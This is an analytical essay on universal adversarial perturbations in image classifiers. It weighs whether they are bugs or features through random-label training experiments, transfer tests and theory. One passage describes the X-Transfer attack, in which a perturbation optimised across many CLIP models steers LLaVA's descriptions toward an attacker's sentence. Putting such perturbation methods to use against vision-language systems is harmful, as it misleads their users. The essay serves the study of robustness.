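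A perturbation can also fool a network almost every time and still fail this test completely. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed image-dependent perturbations that push one ResNet-18 towards the target while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the correct class. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, these perturbations succeeded against the attacked network 99.3% of the time. Nakkiran then trained a new network on the perturbed images, with labels shifted by one class.

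| Perturbations in the training images | Correct label on clean test images | Shifted label on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations ignored them and learned to attach the wrong labels to what the photographs show. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exploit bugs. How well a perturbation fools a network therefore doesn't show whether it exploits a bug or carries non-robust features that generalise, and this is also true of universal perturbations.

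### The universal version

Park and colleagues followed the random-target recipe but added a universal perturbation towards $t$ instead of one computed for each image. They used ResNet-18 networks and ImageNet-M10, the ten-class version of ImageNet in which they had found the birds' heads.

Park and colleagues used one universal perturbation for all the images in a batch, because computing a separate one for every image would have taken too much computation. They left out the images on which the perturbation failed, and reduced the image-dependent training set by the same amount so that neither network had more examples to learn from. They also balanced the labels, because leaving out failures can make the original class informative again. If photographs of trucks were easier to turn into "car" than photographs of birds, trucks would be overrepresented under that label, and a network could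 learn something from the trucks themselves.

For each kind of perturbation they tried several training settings and kept the best test accuracy. Chance is 10% in every row.

| Dataset | Norm budget | Image-dependent perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10 | $\ell_2 \le 6$ | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10 | $\ell_\infty \le 8$ brightness levels | 78.7% | 26.5% |
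| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2 \le 1$ | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Networks trained on universal perturbations beat chance, but by only a fifth to a quarter as much as networks trained on image-dependent ones. The gap is similar on both datasets and under both norms, so it probably isn't specific to one setting. Park and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on the full ImageNet because it would have taken too much compute.

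They also compare the 23.2% with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with fixed random features, which gets more than 30%. Only the final classifier of that network learns, and the other layers keep their random starting values. It presumably trained on correctly labelled photographs, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But the comparison shows that a network can reach 23% by learning very little. A crude property of the image, such as its overall colour, might be enough. Nakkiran gives an example of how such a property could get into a perturbation. Photographs of planes usually contain a lot of blue sky, so the gradient towards "plane" may simply make a picture of a dog bluer. Park and colleagues didn't identify which properties their networks had learned.

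### How many images one perturbation has to serve

Image-dependent and universal perturbations are two ends of a scale defined by $K$, the number of images a single perturbation has to work on. Park and colleagues repeated the training experiment with perturbations computed for several values of $K$.

| Images per perturbation ($K$) | Accuracy on clean test images | Percentage points above chance |
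|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Accuracy falls by 17 percentage points when a perturbation has to work on two images instead of one. It then stays roughly level up to eight images and drops again between 8 and 32. The small rise at four images is probably noise. Park and colleagues used one fixed group of training settings for this series, but the single-image figure matches their tuned result, so tuning may explain part of the first drop. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the tuned figure for fully universal perturbations is only about four points higher than the last row.

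Accuracy is already down to 21.8% by 32 images, but the birds become obvious to a person only from about 64 images upwards. The appearance of visible birds therefore can't be what removes the signal.

Having to share the norm budget between images doesn't seem to explain the lower accuracy. If a perturbation for two images were two image-dependent perturbations added together, each could have only half the permitted norm, and the signal for each image would be weaker. Park and colleagues tested this by computing image-dependent perturbations with a budget of 3 instead of 6, and found that halving the budget didn't reduce accuracy. Networks trained on these perturbations reached 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for perturbations shared by two images with a budget of 6.

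Half is also a pessimistic estimate of each image's share. If the two parts are perpendicular, their squared norms add up, so each part can have a norm of $6/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$. The control is therefore convincing for two images, but it is weaker evidence for larger sets. With 256 images and perpendicular parts, each part would have a norm of $6/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.4$, and Park and colleagues give no result for budgets that small.

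They also varied the kind of images instead of the number. Perturbations computed from images of all kinds gave an accuracy of 23.2%. Using only images of one class, such as dogs, raised this to 23.9%, and using only a single original ImageNet class, such as one breed, raised it to 27.1%. Making the images more alike therefore recovers very little of the signal. The number of images each perturbation has to work on matters much more.

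### Is the remaining signal just leakage?

These accuracies are so low that leaked robust features could in principle explain all the accuracy above chance. Park and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-M10 with two experiments under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the accuracy to explain is 26.5%, and one under the $\ell_2$ budget.

In the shifted-label version, each image receives a universal perturbation towards the next class in the list and is labelled as that class. The robust features then indicate the wrong class, as they did in the version by Ilyas and colleagues. The best network reached 19.1% accuracy, about nine points above chance. Leakage can't explain this result, because any reliance on robust features would have lowered the accuracy. Universal perturbations therefore contain some signal other than leakage.

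Leakage may account for only part of the difference between 26.5% and 19.1%. Shifting the labels removes the benefit of leaked features, but it also lets the network predict every training label by recognising the object in the photograph, a rule that gives wrong answers on the test images. Nakkiran's networks followed this rule on 27% to 40% of test images, even with ordinary image-dependent perturbations.

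The other experiment under this budget adapts Goh's method. Park and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet-M10, froze all its layers except the last, and trained a new final layer on the universally perturbed images with their random labels. If the signal were robust, a robust network's features should capture it at least as well as an ordinary network's.

| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on clean test images |
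|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, different starting weights | 35.0% |
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 26.4% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 22.3% |

The fairest comparison is between the robust network and the ordinary ResNet-18 with different starting weights, because they share an architecture and the perturbations weren't made for either of them. The gap of almost 13 points suggests that a good part of the signal is in features that ordinary networks use and robust ones don't. The exact size of the gap is less reliable, because the VGG-16 is also an ordinary network and is only four points ahead of the robust one.

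The robust features still reach 22.3%, which is 12 points above chance, compared with 16 or 17 points for a network trained from scratch. Leakage could therefore be substantial. However, the robust network is only partly robust. An attacker who stays within the budget lowers its accuracy from 87.6% to 59.2%, so the attacker can evidently change some of the features it uses, and part of the 22.3% may be non-robust signal. Goh avoided this problem by using linear features, whose robustness can be verified exactly, but this method misses more complicated features.

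The third check uses a robust network's labels. A leaked robust feature should be a faint version of something a robust network recognises, so amplifying the perturbation should eventually make the robust network respond. Park and colleagues computed a universal perturbation towards "bird" on an ordinary network and multiplied it by increasing factors. Its targeted success rate rose on that network and on a separately trained ordinary network. The robust network didn't respond at any strength they tried.

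To rule out that the robust network was unable to respond to any universal pattern, they computed a perturbation directly on it, which required an $\ell_2$ norm of 30 instead of 6. The robust network responded to this perturbation as its strength increased, and the same perturbation fooled the ordinary network even when scaled down. So the ordinary network responds to the robust network's bird features, but not the other way round.

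This result makes it unlikely that the perturbation fools an ordinary network through leaked robust features. It is weaker evidence about the training experiment, because a new network can learn from a slight average shift in a feature even if that shift never changes a label. Park and colleagues also describe the test for one target class, and they call linear scaling a simple proxy because they cannot adjust robust and non-robust content separately.

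People can see a bird's head in the magnified perturbation, yet the robust network in the scaling test doesn't classify the amplified version as a bird. Park and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features may be very faint but intelligible cues, such as the outline of a small head. Researchers often assume instead that non-robust features are unintelligible and that robust ones are the kind people use.

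### Why does such a strong pattern teach so little?

When a network is shown only the targeted universal perturbation used to attack it, it predicts the target label. When it is shown only an image-dependent perturbation, its scores are much more like those it gives to noise. In the training experiment, however, a new network learns less about the target class from universal perturbations than from image-dependent ones.

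The two results don't contradict each other, because a network can respond strongly to a pattern that real photographs never contain. If one network happened to respond strongly to a barcode, it would give the barcode the target label when shown it alone, but a new network trained on the barcode would learn nothing about photographs. Universal perturbations, however, come from networks trained on real photographs and often look like the target class, so one would expect a new network to learn more about photographs from them than from barcodes.

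#### Too few patterns?

The most obvious difference between the two training sets is that image-dependent perturbations add a different pattern to every image, while universal ones repeat the same pattern many times. Universal perturbations may therefore expose the new network to only a small sample of what distinguishes the class.

Park and colleagues increased the number of different universal perturbations, but accuracy rose only marginally. Making the patterns look more varied also had a limited effect. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because repeated runs for the same target tend to produce the same elements, such as a bird's head, in different places, so the extra perturbations may add little information.

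Perturbations shared by two images provide a better argument. In a training set built from them, each pattern appears only twice, yet accuracy is already well below that for image-dependent perturbations. Lack of variety can't be the main reason for that first drop, though it may contribute to the later ones.

There is also a theoretical case in which a single pattern per class is enough. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and two classes, $y = \pm 1$, trained on images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Such a network ends up with a flat decision boundary, and the perturbation that crosses it most efficiently towards the label $y^{adv}$ is

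$$\eta = \varepsilon\, y^{adv}\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}$$

with positive weights $\lambda_k$. The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training images, added for one class and subtracted for the other. The image under attack doesn't appear in the formula except as one term of that sum, so every image with the same target gets the same perturbation. Kumano and colleagues don't discuss universal perturbations, but this one would be a candidate for any image.

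For two training images with equal weights, $(1, 0)$ with label +1 and $(0, 1)$ with label −1, the perturbation towards +1 points along $(1, -1)$. A new image $(0.8, 0.3)$ has an inner product of $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ with that direction. Because this is positive, the same vector that pushes images across the boundary can also be used to classify the new image as +1, the class of the training image it resembles more.

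Kumano and colleagues show that when a new network is trained on such perturbed images with random labels, its boundary has two parts. One comes from the mislabelled photographs, and the other is the original boundary multiplied by a positive factor. For a test image that is weakly related to all the training images, the second part grows faster than the first by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, so with enough training images the new network makes the same decisions as the original. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) extends the result to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution.

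When the boundary is flat, repeating one pattern doesn't stop a network from learning, so the gap that Park and colleagues measured must depend on something a flat boundary lacks. In a deep network, the best perturbation varies from image to image, and a pattern that works on every image has to be a compromise.

#### A shortcut that works only in training?

Another possibility is that the new network learns to detect the perturbation itself. Suppose it measures how much of the pattern $v$ an image contains by taking an inner product. For a perturbed image this gives

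$$v \cdot (x + v) = v \cdot x + \|v\|_2^2$$

With a norm of 6, the last term is 36 for every perturbed image and absent for every clean one. The detector can therefore predict the training labels very well even if $v \cdot x$ is no larger for birds than for trucks, but it would then be useless on the test set. Once the network has fitted the training labels this way, further training does little to make it learn other features. Image-dependent perturbations don't allow this shortcut because they have no fixed pattern to detect.

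Park and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images during training, which makes it harder for the networks to memorise an exact pattern. They report that the networks overfitted without these changes. But a convolutional network can detect a repeated texture wherever it appears, so the changes may not be enough to prevent memorisation.

The frozen-feature experiment supports the shortcut explanation, although Park and colleagues used it only to study leakage. A network trained from scratch reached 26.5%, while a new final layer on top of an ordinary network's features reached 36.9%. The final layer can't learn to detect particular pixels and has to work with features that are useful for photographs. Its higher score suggests that the perturbations contain some signal that networks trained from scratch miss.

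Even so, 36.9% is very low for those features. With its original final layer, the same kind of network classifies 95.7% of clean test images correctly. That layer would also fit the perturbed training set, because Park and colleagues kept only the images on which the attack had succeeded. So there was a final layer that works on both kinds of image, but training found a different one that fits the perturbed images and fails on most clean ones. This could happen if universal perturbations towards "bird" produce a combination of features that is easy to separate from the other classes but that real birds rarely produce. To confirm this, one would have to repeat the experiment with image-dependent perturbations and see whether the new final layer does much better.

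The shortcut explains the drop at two images poorly, because each pattern recurs too rarely there to be worth memorising. It fits better with the drop between 8 and 32 images, where patterns start to recur considerably.

#### Only the cues that work everywhere?

Park and colleagues suggest that different photographs contain different non-robust features, and that a perturbation for several photographs has to deal with all of them. An image-dependent perturbation can use whatever is easiest to change in its own image, which might be the texture of some leaves in one photograph and the edge of a shadow in another. Over a training set, thousands of these perturbations could together cover much of what distinguishes the target class. A universal perturbation can use only the cues that work on almost any background, and there may be few of these.

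This explanation fits the drop at two images, which neither a smaller budget nor repetition explains. It also fits the appearance of the patterns, since a strong local cue such as a bird's head should work on many backgrounds. But a head is a useful cue for real birds too, so the explanation holds only if a single cue is not enough to classify photographs in which the head is turned away, hidden or much larger than in the pattern.

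The results for similar images are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Photographs of one breed of dog should leave more cues available than photographs from the whole dataset, but they raise the accuracy only from 23.2% to 27.1%. Perhaps two photographs of terriers differ as much in the details that matter to the network as photographs of a terrier and a truck. The explanation also predicts a steady decline in accuracy as more images are added, but the measured accuracy is flat from two images to eight. It seems most likely that selection removes part of the signal immediately and shortcuts hide much of the rest as repetition increases, though no experiment has yet separated the two effects.

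#### How a noise-like pattern can teach

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition explains how image-dependent perturbations can look like noise to a network and still contain so much signal. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but if 50 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates each by 0.2, the target receives $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$, as much as if it had been fully present.

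A perturbation of this kind would look like noise, because it consists of many small changes to features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Gorton and Lewis say a new network could still learn from it, because the features it combines are useful. Their experiments support a link between superposition and vulnerability. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed the robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, robust training was followed by what looked like less superposition. However, they didn't test their explanation of the relabelled dataset, and it isn't obvious why a new network with its own overlaps would learn the right classes from another network's interference. They also treat noise-like structure as typical of adversarial perturbations, so their account would need an addition to cover universal ones, which contain visible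 objects.

### "Not bugs" but "features"?

The title *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* borrows its wording from Ilyas and colleagues, and Benz and colleagues present their claim as an extension of that work. Their evidence is that score lists are correlated and that perturbations computed on unrelated photographs succeed. Neither result involves training a new network, so neither tests whether a universal perturbation is a feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

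In that sense, the title's claim that universal perturbations are features is true but weak. Universal perturbations do contain signal that generalises, and the results with shifted labels show that leakage doesn't fully explain this. But image-dependent perturbations, which Benz and colleagues describe as behaving like noise, contain several times as much signal that a new network can use. Even if these perturbations form features only in combination with their image, as Benz and colleagues propose, the signal is still real, because the labels are random and the photographs themselves therefore contribute nothing. According to the theory of Kumano and colleagues, a network can learn even from perturbations added to random noise.

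The "not bugs" claim has less support. It requires evidence that universal perturbations fool networks because of the signal that generalises. Nakkiran's perturbations fool a network almost perfectly without any such signal, so the small amount of it in universal perturbations could be incidental to their effect. The scaling test shows that the effect doesn't depend on features that a robust network recognises, but it can't distinguish a non-robust feature of real birds from a peculiarity that ordinary networks share.

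Features that pass the test of Ilyas and colleagues may also be of little use outside classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tested non-robust features that work well for classification in three other kinds of training: contrastive learning, where a network learns which images are versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, where it fills in missing parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Unlike robust or natural features, they were of little use in any of these, and the paper concludes that they are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training. If that is right, even the 74.5% for image-dependent perturbations measures little beyond usefulness for labelling images.

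The title also covers more than the training experiments do. In those experiments, Park and colleagues used only targeted perturbations, and they infer that untargeted ones may be similar because these tend to send most images to one label. Untargeted perturbations, whose dominant label nobody chooses (such as "brain coral" on VGG-16), could contain more generalisable signal than targeted ones, or none.

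## Do these features belong to the data or to the particular network?

If photographs of sea lions share some property that helps to classify them, networks trained separately on those photographs should tend to learn it. A perturbation that imitates the property should then make all of them predict "sea lion", including networks not used to compute it. If the perturbation instead exploits a quirk of one network's weights, it should not work on the others. Researchers call success on other networks transfer. Targeted transfer is a harder test because the other networks have to predict the chosen label, not just any wrong one.

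The test can mislead in both directions. Two networks of the same design may share a quirk that has nothing to do with sea lions, and a network may miss a property of photographs that other designs pick up. It therefore matters how different the networks are.

### "Sea lion" on five networks

Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" perturbation on each of five ImageNet networks and tested each one on all five. The table gives the percentage of images that each network labelled "sea lion".

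| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.61 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 62.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 82.90 | 13.69 | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 44.53 | 75.61 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 70.20 |

Excluding the two VGG networks' effect on each other, 18 combinations test transfer, and the rate never exceeds 1.7%. In ten of them, it is at most 0.03%. Real sea lions make up 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, so in these ten cases the perturbation caused almost no other images to be classified as sea lions and probably kept the networks from recognizing most of the real ones.

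All five networks learned from ImageNet photographs, so GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 had the same opportunity as the VGG networks to learn any features that belong to the data. But only VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, responded strongly to each other's perturbations. The features evidently depend heavily on the network's design. ResNet-152's perturbation was a small exception, producing "sea lion" on VGG-16 about sixteen times as often as expected by chance.

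Zhang and colleagues also compared the networks' perturbations by correlating class scores. The correlations between the VGG networks were 0.48 and 0.55, depending on the direction of transfer, and no other pair exceeded 0.36. VGG-16's perturbation reached 0.36 on AlexNet, even though AlexNet classified only 0.03% of the perturbed images as sea lions. A perturbation can therefore keep some of its effect on the scores without making the target the top class. The targeted success rate doesn't capture this partial transfer, and it would also miss cases where a network labeled the images "otter" or "dugong" instead. A list of the most frequent wrong labels on each network would show whether this happened.

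### Why a wrong label is weak evidence

The same perturbations look much more transferable on the untargeted measure. On the 18 combinations, 35% to 60% of images received a wrong label, and between the two VGG networks 83% did. Zhang and colleagues call this untargeted transfer reasonably good.

Zhang and colleagues' ratio would also count images that the network gets wrong even without a perturbation. In Jetley and colleagues' downsampling experiment, AlexNet misclassified about 42% of clean images. The perturbations from the other four networks produced ratios of 53% to 54% on AlexNet, so they may have added only about twelve percentage points.

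The added errors don't have to come from a shared feature either. A pattern such as the Perlin noise of Co and colleagues may disturb the edge detectors in many networks and cause different mistakes in each. Suppose a perturbation shifts the scores for classes A, B and C by $(+5, -1, -2)$ in one network and by $(-2, -1, +5)$ in another. It fools both networks, so an untargeted ratio counts this as successful transfer, even though the pattern acts as evidence for A in the first and for C in the second.

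### Universal perturbations transfer less than image-dependent ones

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that different networks share. Park and colleagues therefore used transfer as a second measure of such features, alongside the training experiment with random labels. They computed targeted perturbations on a ten-class ResNet-18, then tested them on a VGG-16 and on another ResNet-18 initialized with different random weights. They used only images on which the perturbation had fooled the original network, and left out images that already belonged to the target class.

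Image-dependent perturbations produced the target label more often than universal ones for every class on both new networks. This agrees with the training experiment, where universal perturbations also contained less usable signal. The result is perhaps surprising, because people can recognise the target class in many universal perturbations but rarely in image-dependent ones.

However, the comparison may favour image-dependent perturbations. A perturbation computed for one image can push it far past the decision boundary, while a universal one with the same size limit may only just succeed on many images. If the target label leads by 20 points with the image-dependent perturbation and by 2 with the universal one, and a new network responds half as strongly to both, the image with the larger lead is much more likely to keep the target label. Requiring success on the original network doesn't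 remove this difference. Removing it would require comparing images on which the two kinds of perturbation gave the target a similar lead.

Universal perturbations transfer to some extent in this setting. As Park and colleagues amplified a "bird" perturbation, a separately trained ordinary network classified more images as "bird". That network had the same ten broad classes, so this result is compatible with the "sea lion" perturbation's failure to transfer among 1,000 narrow classes. Two networks may have enough in common to distinguish birds from trucks, but not enough to distinguish sea lions from every similar animal.

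### Computing one perturbation on many networks

A perturbation computed on one network has no reason to prefer features that other networks share. *X-Transfer Attacks* changes this by computing a single perturbation on up to 64 CLIP models. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a sentence $t$ and looks for a perturbation that brings every perturbed image close to it:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le 12/255} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{sim}\big(g_i(x+v),\, h_i(t)\big)\right]$$

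Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the image and text encoders of the $i$-th model, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how similar their outputs are. Using all the models at every step would be slow, so the algorithm picks a quarter of them each time. It favours those that the current perturbation fools least, with a bonus for models it has rarely chosen. This rule accounts for little of the attack's success. In the untargeted version with 16 models, the average success rate was 69.2% with the rule and 66.9% with random choice.

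The researchers tested the targeted perturbations on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used in the optimisation. They added the target sentence to each dataset's list of class captions and counted a success when it became the closest match to the perturbed image. They averaged the results over ten target sentences.

| Models used | ImageNet | Food101 | CIFAR-100 | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
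| 16 | 50.1% | 72.0% | 99.1% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 56.0% | 77.9% | 99.6% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 79.6% | 99.8% | 80.4% |

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the target as an extra option, chance is about 0.1%. The rates are hundreds of times higher, whereas the "sea lion" perturbations mostly stayed near or below chance. The rates may even underestimate how often the attack works. One example sentence in the paper describes a great white shark flying over a bridge, and "great white shark" is also an ImageNet class. If an encoder chose that class, the attack would count as a failure.

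Seven of the nine test encoders learned from image collections that none of the 16 models had used. The attack's average success rate on ImageNet across all nine was 50.1%, so even if it always worked on the other two, it must have averaged at least about 36% on these seven. The shared response therefore doesn't depend on training with the same collection. But all these collections come largely from the public web and probably contain many of the same or similar pictures.

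The target also affected the output of language models attached to the encoders. When the shark perturbation was added to a city skyline, LLaVA-7B described a shark flying over a city. When the target sentence was a threat to destroy someone's belongings, LLaVA-7B described a cityscape with luggage and bags. These are selected examples, but the luggage suggests that the perturbation conveyed part of the sentence's meaning to a system that had learned to write text rather than match images with captions.

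This is the best evidence so far that many networks can recognise the same thing in a small universal pattern. It does not show that they do so with ordinary universal perturbations, because the optimisation here kept only what worked on many models. *X-Transfer Attacks* gives no targeted results for a single model, so we can't tell how much of the transfer comes from using many. In the untargeted version, the average success rate rose from 48.4% with one model to 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. Success there means the share of the encoder's original accuracy that the attack removes.

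The result is limited evidence about the data, because all the models learned to match images with captions and many had related architectures. Patterns computed on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on vision transformers, although patterns from transformers did work on convolutional encoders. Architecture therefore still influences which features a network responds to. The images used to compute the pattern mattered less. The average untargeted success rate was 65.4% with COCO photographs and 69.2% with ImageNet ones.

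A perturbation computed jointly on three ordinary classifiers (DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) destroyed 50.8% of the CLIP encoders' accuracy on average, slightly more than the pattern from a single CLIP model. On ImageNet the figures were 30.9% and 31.2%, respectively. Networks trained on class labels and networks trained on captions evidently share some weaknesses. But this is untargeted transfer, so the shared weakness could be a general sensitivity to certain textures. Making a "sea lion" perturbation on several classifiers and checking whether CLIP classifies the perturbed images as "sea lion" would be a much better test.

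Fine-tuning on adversarial examples removed most of the effect. On two CLIP encoders trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels, the untargeted perturbations destroyed only 13.4% and 6.6% of accuracy on average. These encoders are therefore largely insensitive to whatever the ordinary encoders share. This would be expected if the shared features were non-robust features of the data, but also if they came from a general weakness of ordinary training, so the result can't distinguish the two. The fine-tuning also didn't protect against every attack. Perturbations under an $\ell_2$ penalty destroyed 58.3% and 27.0% of accuracy, and visible patches destroyed about 96% on both encoders.

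### Bugs, features and shortcuts

Nakkiran defines a bug as an aberration in the classifier that is not an intrinsic property of the data distribution. Nakkiran's construction penalised transfer to ten other networks, which is nearly the reverse of the CLIP attack in *X-Transfer Attacks*, which rewarded transfer. Both succeeded with perturbations of small norm, so a network has some weaknesses of its own and some that it shares with others. An attack on a single network can use any mixture of the two.

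In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that the original argument requires only that some adversarial examples are features. They also see the fact that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer as support for a link between transfer and non-robust features.

The reply defends the original argument well, but it makes it harder to claim that universal perturbations are features. If transfer between networks is the test for a feature in the data, the "sea lion" perturbations from single networks mostly fail it. But Nakkiran's result doesn't prove that every perturbation with poor transfer is a bug. His perturbations didn't transfer, and a new network didn't learn from them. Those of Park and colleagues transferred less than image-dependent ones, but a new network did learn a little from them. A mixture of bugs and features would explain the weaker results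 on both measures.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* raises the possibility that a feature is a shortcut that works for one kind of training, which would place it between a quirk of one network and a property of the data. Its researchers trained networks with labels and in three other ways on versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small pictures in 200 classes) that kept only non-robust features. To measure usefulness, they divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on ordinary images. For example, accuracies of 40% with non-robust features and 80% with ordinary images would give a usefulness of 0.5.

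For the kind of training that did worst, the ratio for the non-robust version was 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet. Images containing only robust features gave 0.791 and 0.672. When training used labels, the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet still reached 0.645, so its usefulness depended strongly on the kind of training. Some signal may remain even where the ratios are low. If ordinary images gave an accuracy of only 20% on Tiny-ImageNet, a ratio of 0.134 would mean an accuracy of 2.7%, more than five times chance. But the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder, and that classifier might beat chance even with an untrained encoder.

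They then tested transfer with image-dependent perturbations on CIFAR-10. The perturbations transferred well between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3 networks trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. The training objective therefore mattered more than the architecture in this experiment. The results for "sea lion" seem to contradict this, because those perturbations hardly transferred between networks with the same objective but different architectures. However, that test was targeted, unlike the one on CIFAR-10.

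This account predicts that a universal perturbation computed on a classifier will have little effect on a network trained without labels. None of these studies tested this prediction. Perturbations computed on classifiers did weaken CLIP, but this is only partial evidence against the prediction. Captions, like labels, often name the objects in a picture, so CLIP may need many of the same shortcuts as an ImageNet classifier.

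The account also sets a higher standard for a feature than Ilyas and colleagues do. A blue sky helps to recognise planes whether or not a network trained to fill in missing patches learns to use it. A feature that fails the broader test has limited uses, but the correlation may still be present in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also questions the category of robust features. Networks trained on the "robust" version of CIFAR-10 kept only 3.5% accuracy under a strong attack when they learned from labels, and 0.2% with contrastive learning. The paper concludes that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

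#### Features that share space

The superposition account of Gorton and Lewis is another middle position, in which the individual features may come from the data and the overlaps between them from the network.

Suppose a network stores five features, A to E, in two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$. Directions two places apart overlap by $\cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$. If B and E are A's neighbours, an attacker can raise A by about 0.62 by adding one unit of each. Another network may learn the same five features but store them in the order A, C, E, B, D. B and E are then both two places from A, so the same attack fails and lowers A by about 1.62.

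The attack would transfer if the features were arranged in the same way in both networks. The data could cause this by influencing the arrangement, for example because overlap does little harm when features rarely occur together. Perturbations might then transfer well between close relatives such as VGG-16 and VGG-19 because their arrangements are similar. Computing a perturbation on many networks would cancel the overlaps that differ between them and leave either the overlaps they share or the target's own features, such as a bird's head. This explanation fits the CLIP results, but so would several others. Testing it would require measuring the overlaps in two networks and using them to predict which targeted perturbations transfer.

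### When the attack direction comes from the data

Under strong assumptions, one can prove that different networks share an attack direction. Frei, Vardi and colleagues did so in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) for two-layer networks with ReLU units. Their data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster $j$ has a label $y_j = \pm 1$ and a mean $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, with random noise around it, and the means are nearly perpendicular to one another. The theorem concerns the solutions that gradient descent with extremely small steps approaches after long training. All of these networks are vulnerable along

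$$z = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\mu_j$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the length. The attack direction is therefore a single combination of the cluster means, in which each mean counts equally and the label determines its sign. Subtracting $z$ turns almost all positive examples negative, and adding it turns almost all negative examples positive. With two classes, either choice amounts to a targeted universal perturbation, and its target is the dominant label.

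A linear classifier shows why the perturbation can be small. If the means are perpendicular, the weights $w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j \mu_j$ give each mean a score of $+1$ or $-1$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{k/d}$, so every mean lies $\sqrt{d/k}$ from the boundary. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, the means have length 100, but a step of just over 10 along $w$ changes the label. Every cluster contributes to $w$, so the attacker can exploit all of them at once.

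The direction belongs to the data in the sense that it depends only on the clusters and their labels, so a perturbation for one such network should also work on another trained on the same distribution. But the data don't make the vulnerability inevitable. In the same example, the cluster means are perpendicular vectors of length 100, which puts them about 141 apart. A classifier that assigns each point to the nearest mean has boundaries halfway between them, about 71 from each. Frei and colleagues prove that much more robust two-layer networks exist too, but training doesn't lead to them, so the network's sensitivity to the direction comes from how it learns.

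The theorem covers shallow networks that classify data with two classes and widely separated clusters. Photograph classification does not closely match any of these conditions. The theorem also predicts better transfer than the "sea lion" perturbations show. Two solutions for a deep network can classify photographs equally well but combine the available cues differently, which the theorem's formula does not allow.

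The theory of Kumano and colleagues has a similar formula for networks with a flat boundary, but with a weighted sum of training images in place of the cluster means. This allows the direction to belong partly to the training sample. Take two networks trained on separate sets of $N$ images, with equal weights and images of equal length. Let $\rho$ be the average inner product of two different images, multiplied by both labels and divided by the squared length. For large $N$, the cosine similarity between the two attack directions is then roughly

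$$\frac{N\rho}{1+N\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0.001$, the similarity is 0.09 with 100 images and 0.91 with 10,000. As the number of images grows, what the classes have in common comes to contribute more to the sum than the individual images do. The theorem's assumption that training images are nearly perpendicular keeps $\rho$ small, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two networks trained on different images share a direction.

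It guarantees that a new network trained on the perturbations will copy the original's decisions, including its mistakes, so the new network does well on real photographs only if the original did.

Nakkiran's perturbations don't contradict this guarantee, because it applies only to the perturbation that crosses the boundary most efficiently. His had to avoid directions that would fool the other ten networks, which probably ruled out the most efficient one. Universal perturbations in deep networks are also compromises, since each has to work on thousands of images with differently oriented boundaries. Neither theorem establishes how much of the shared direction remains after that compromise.
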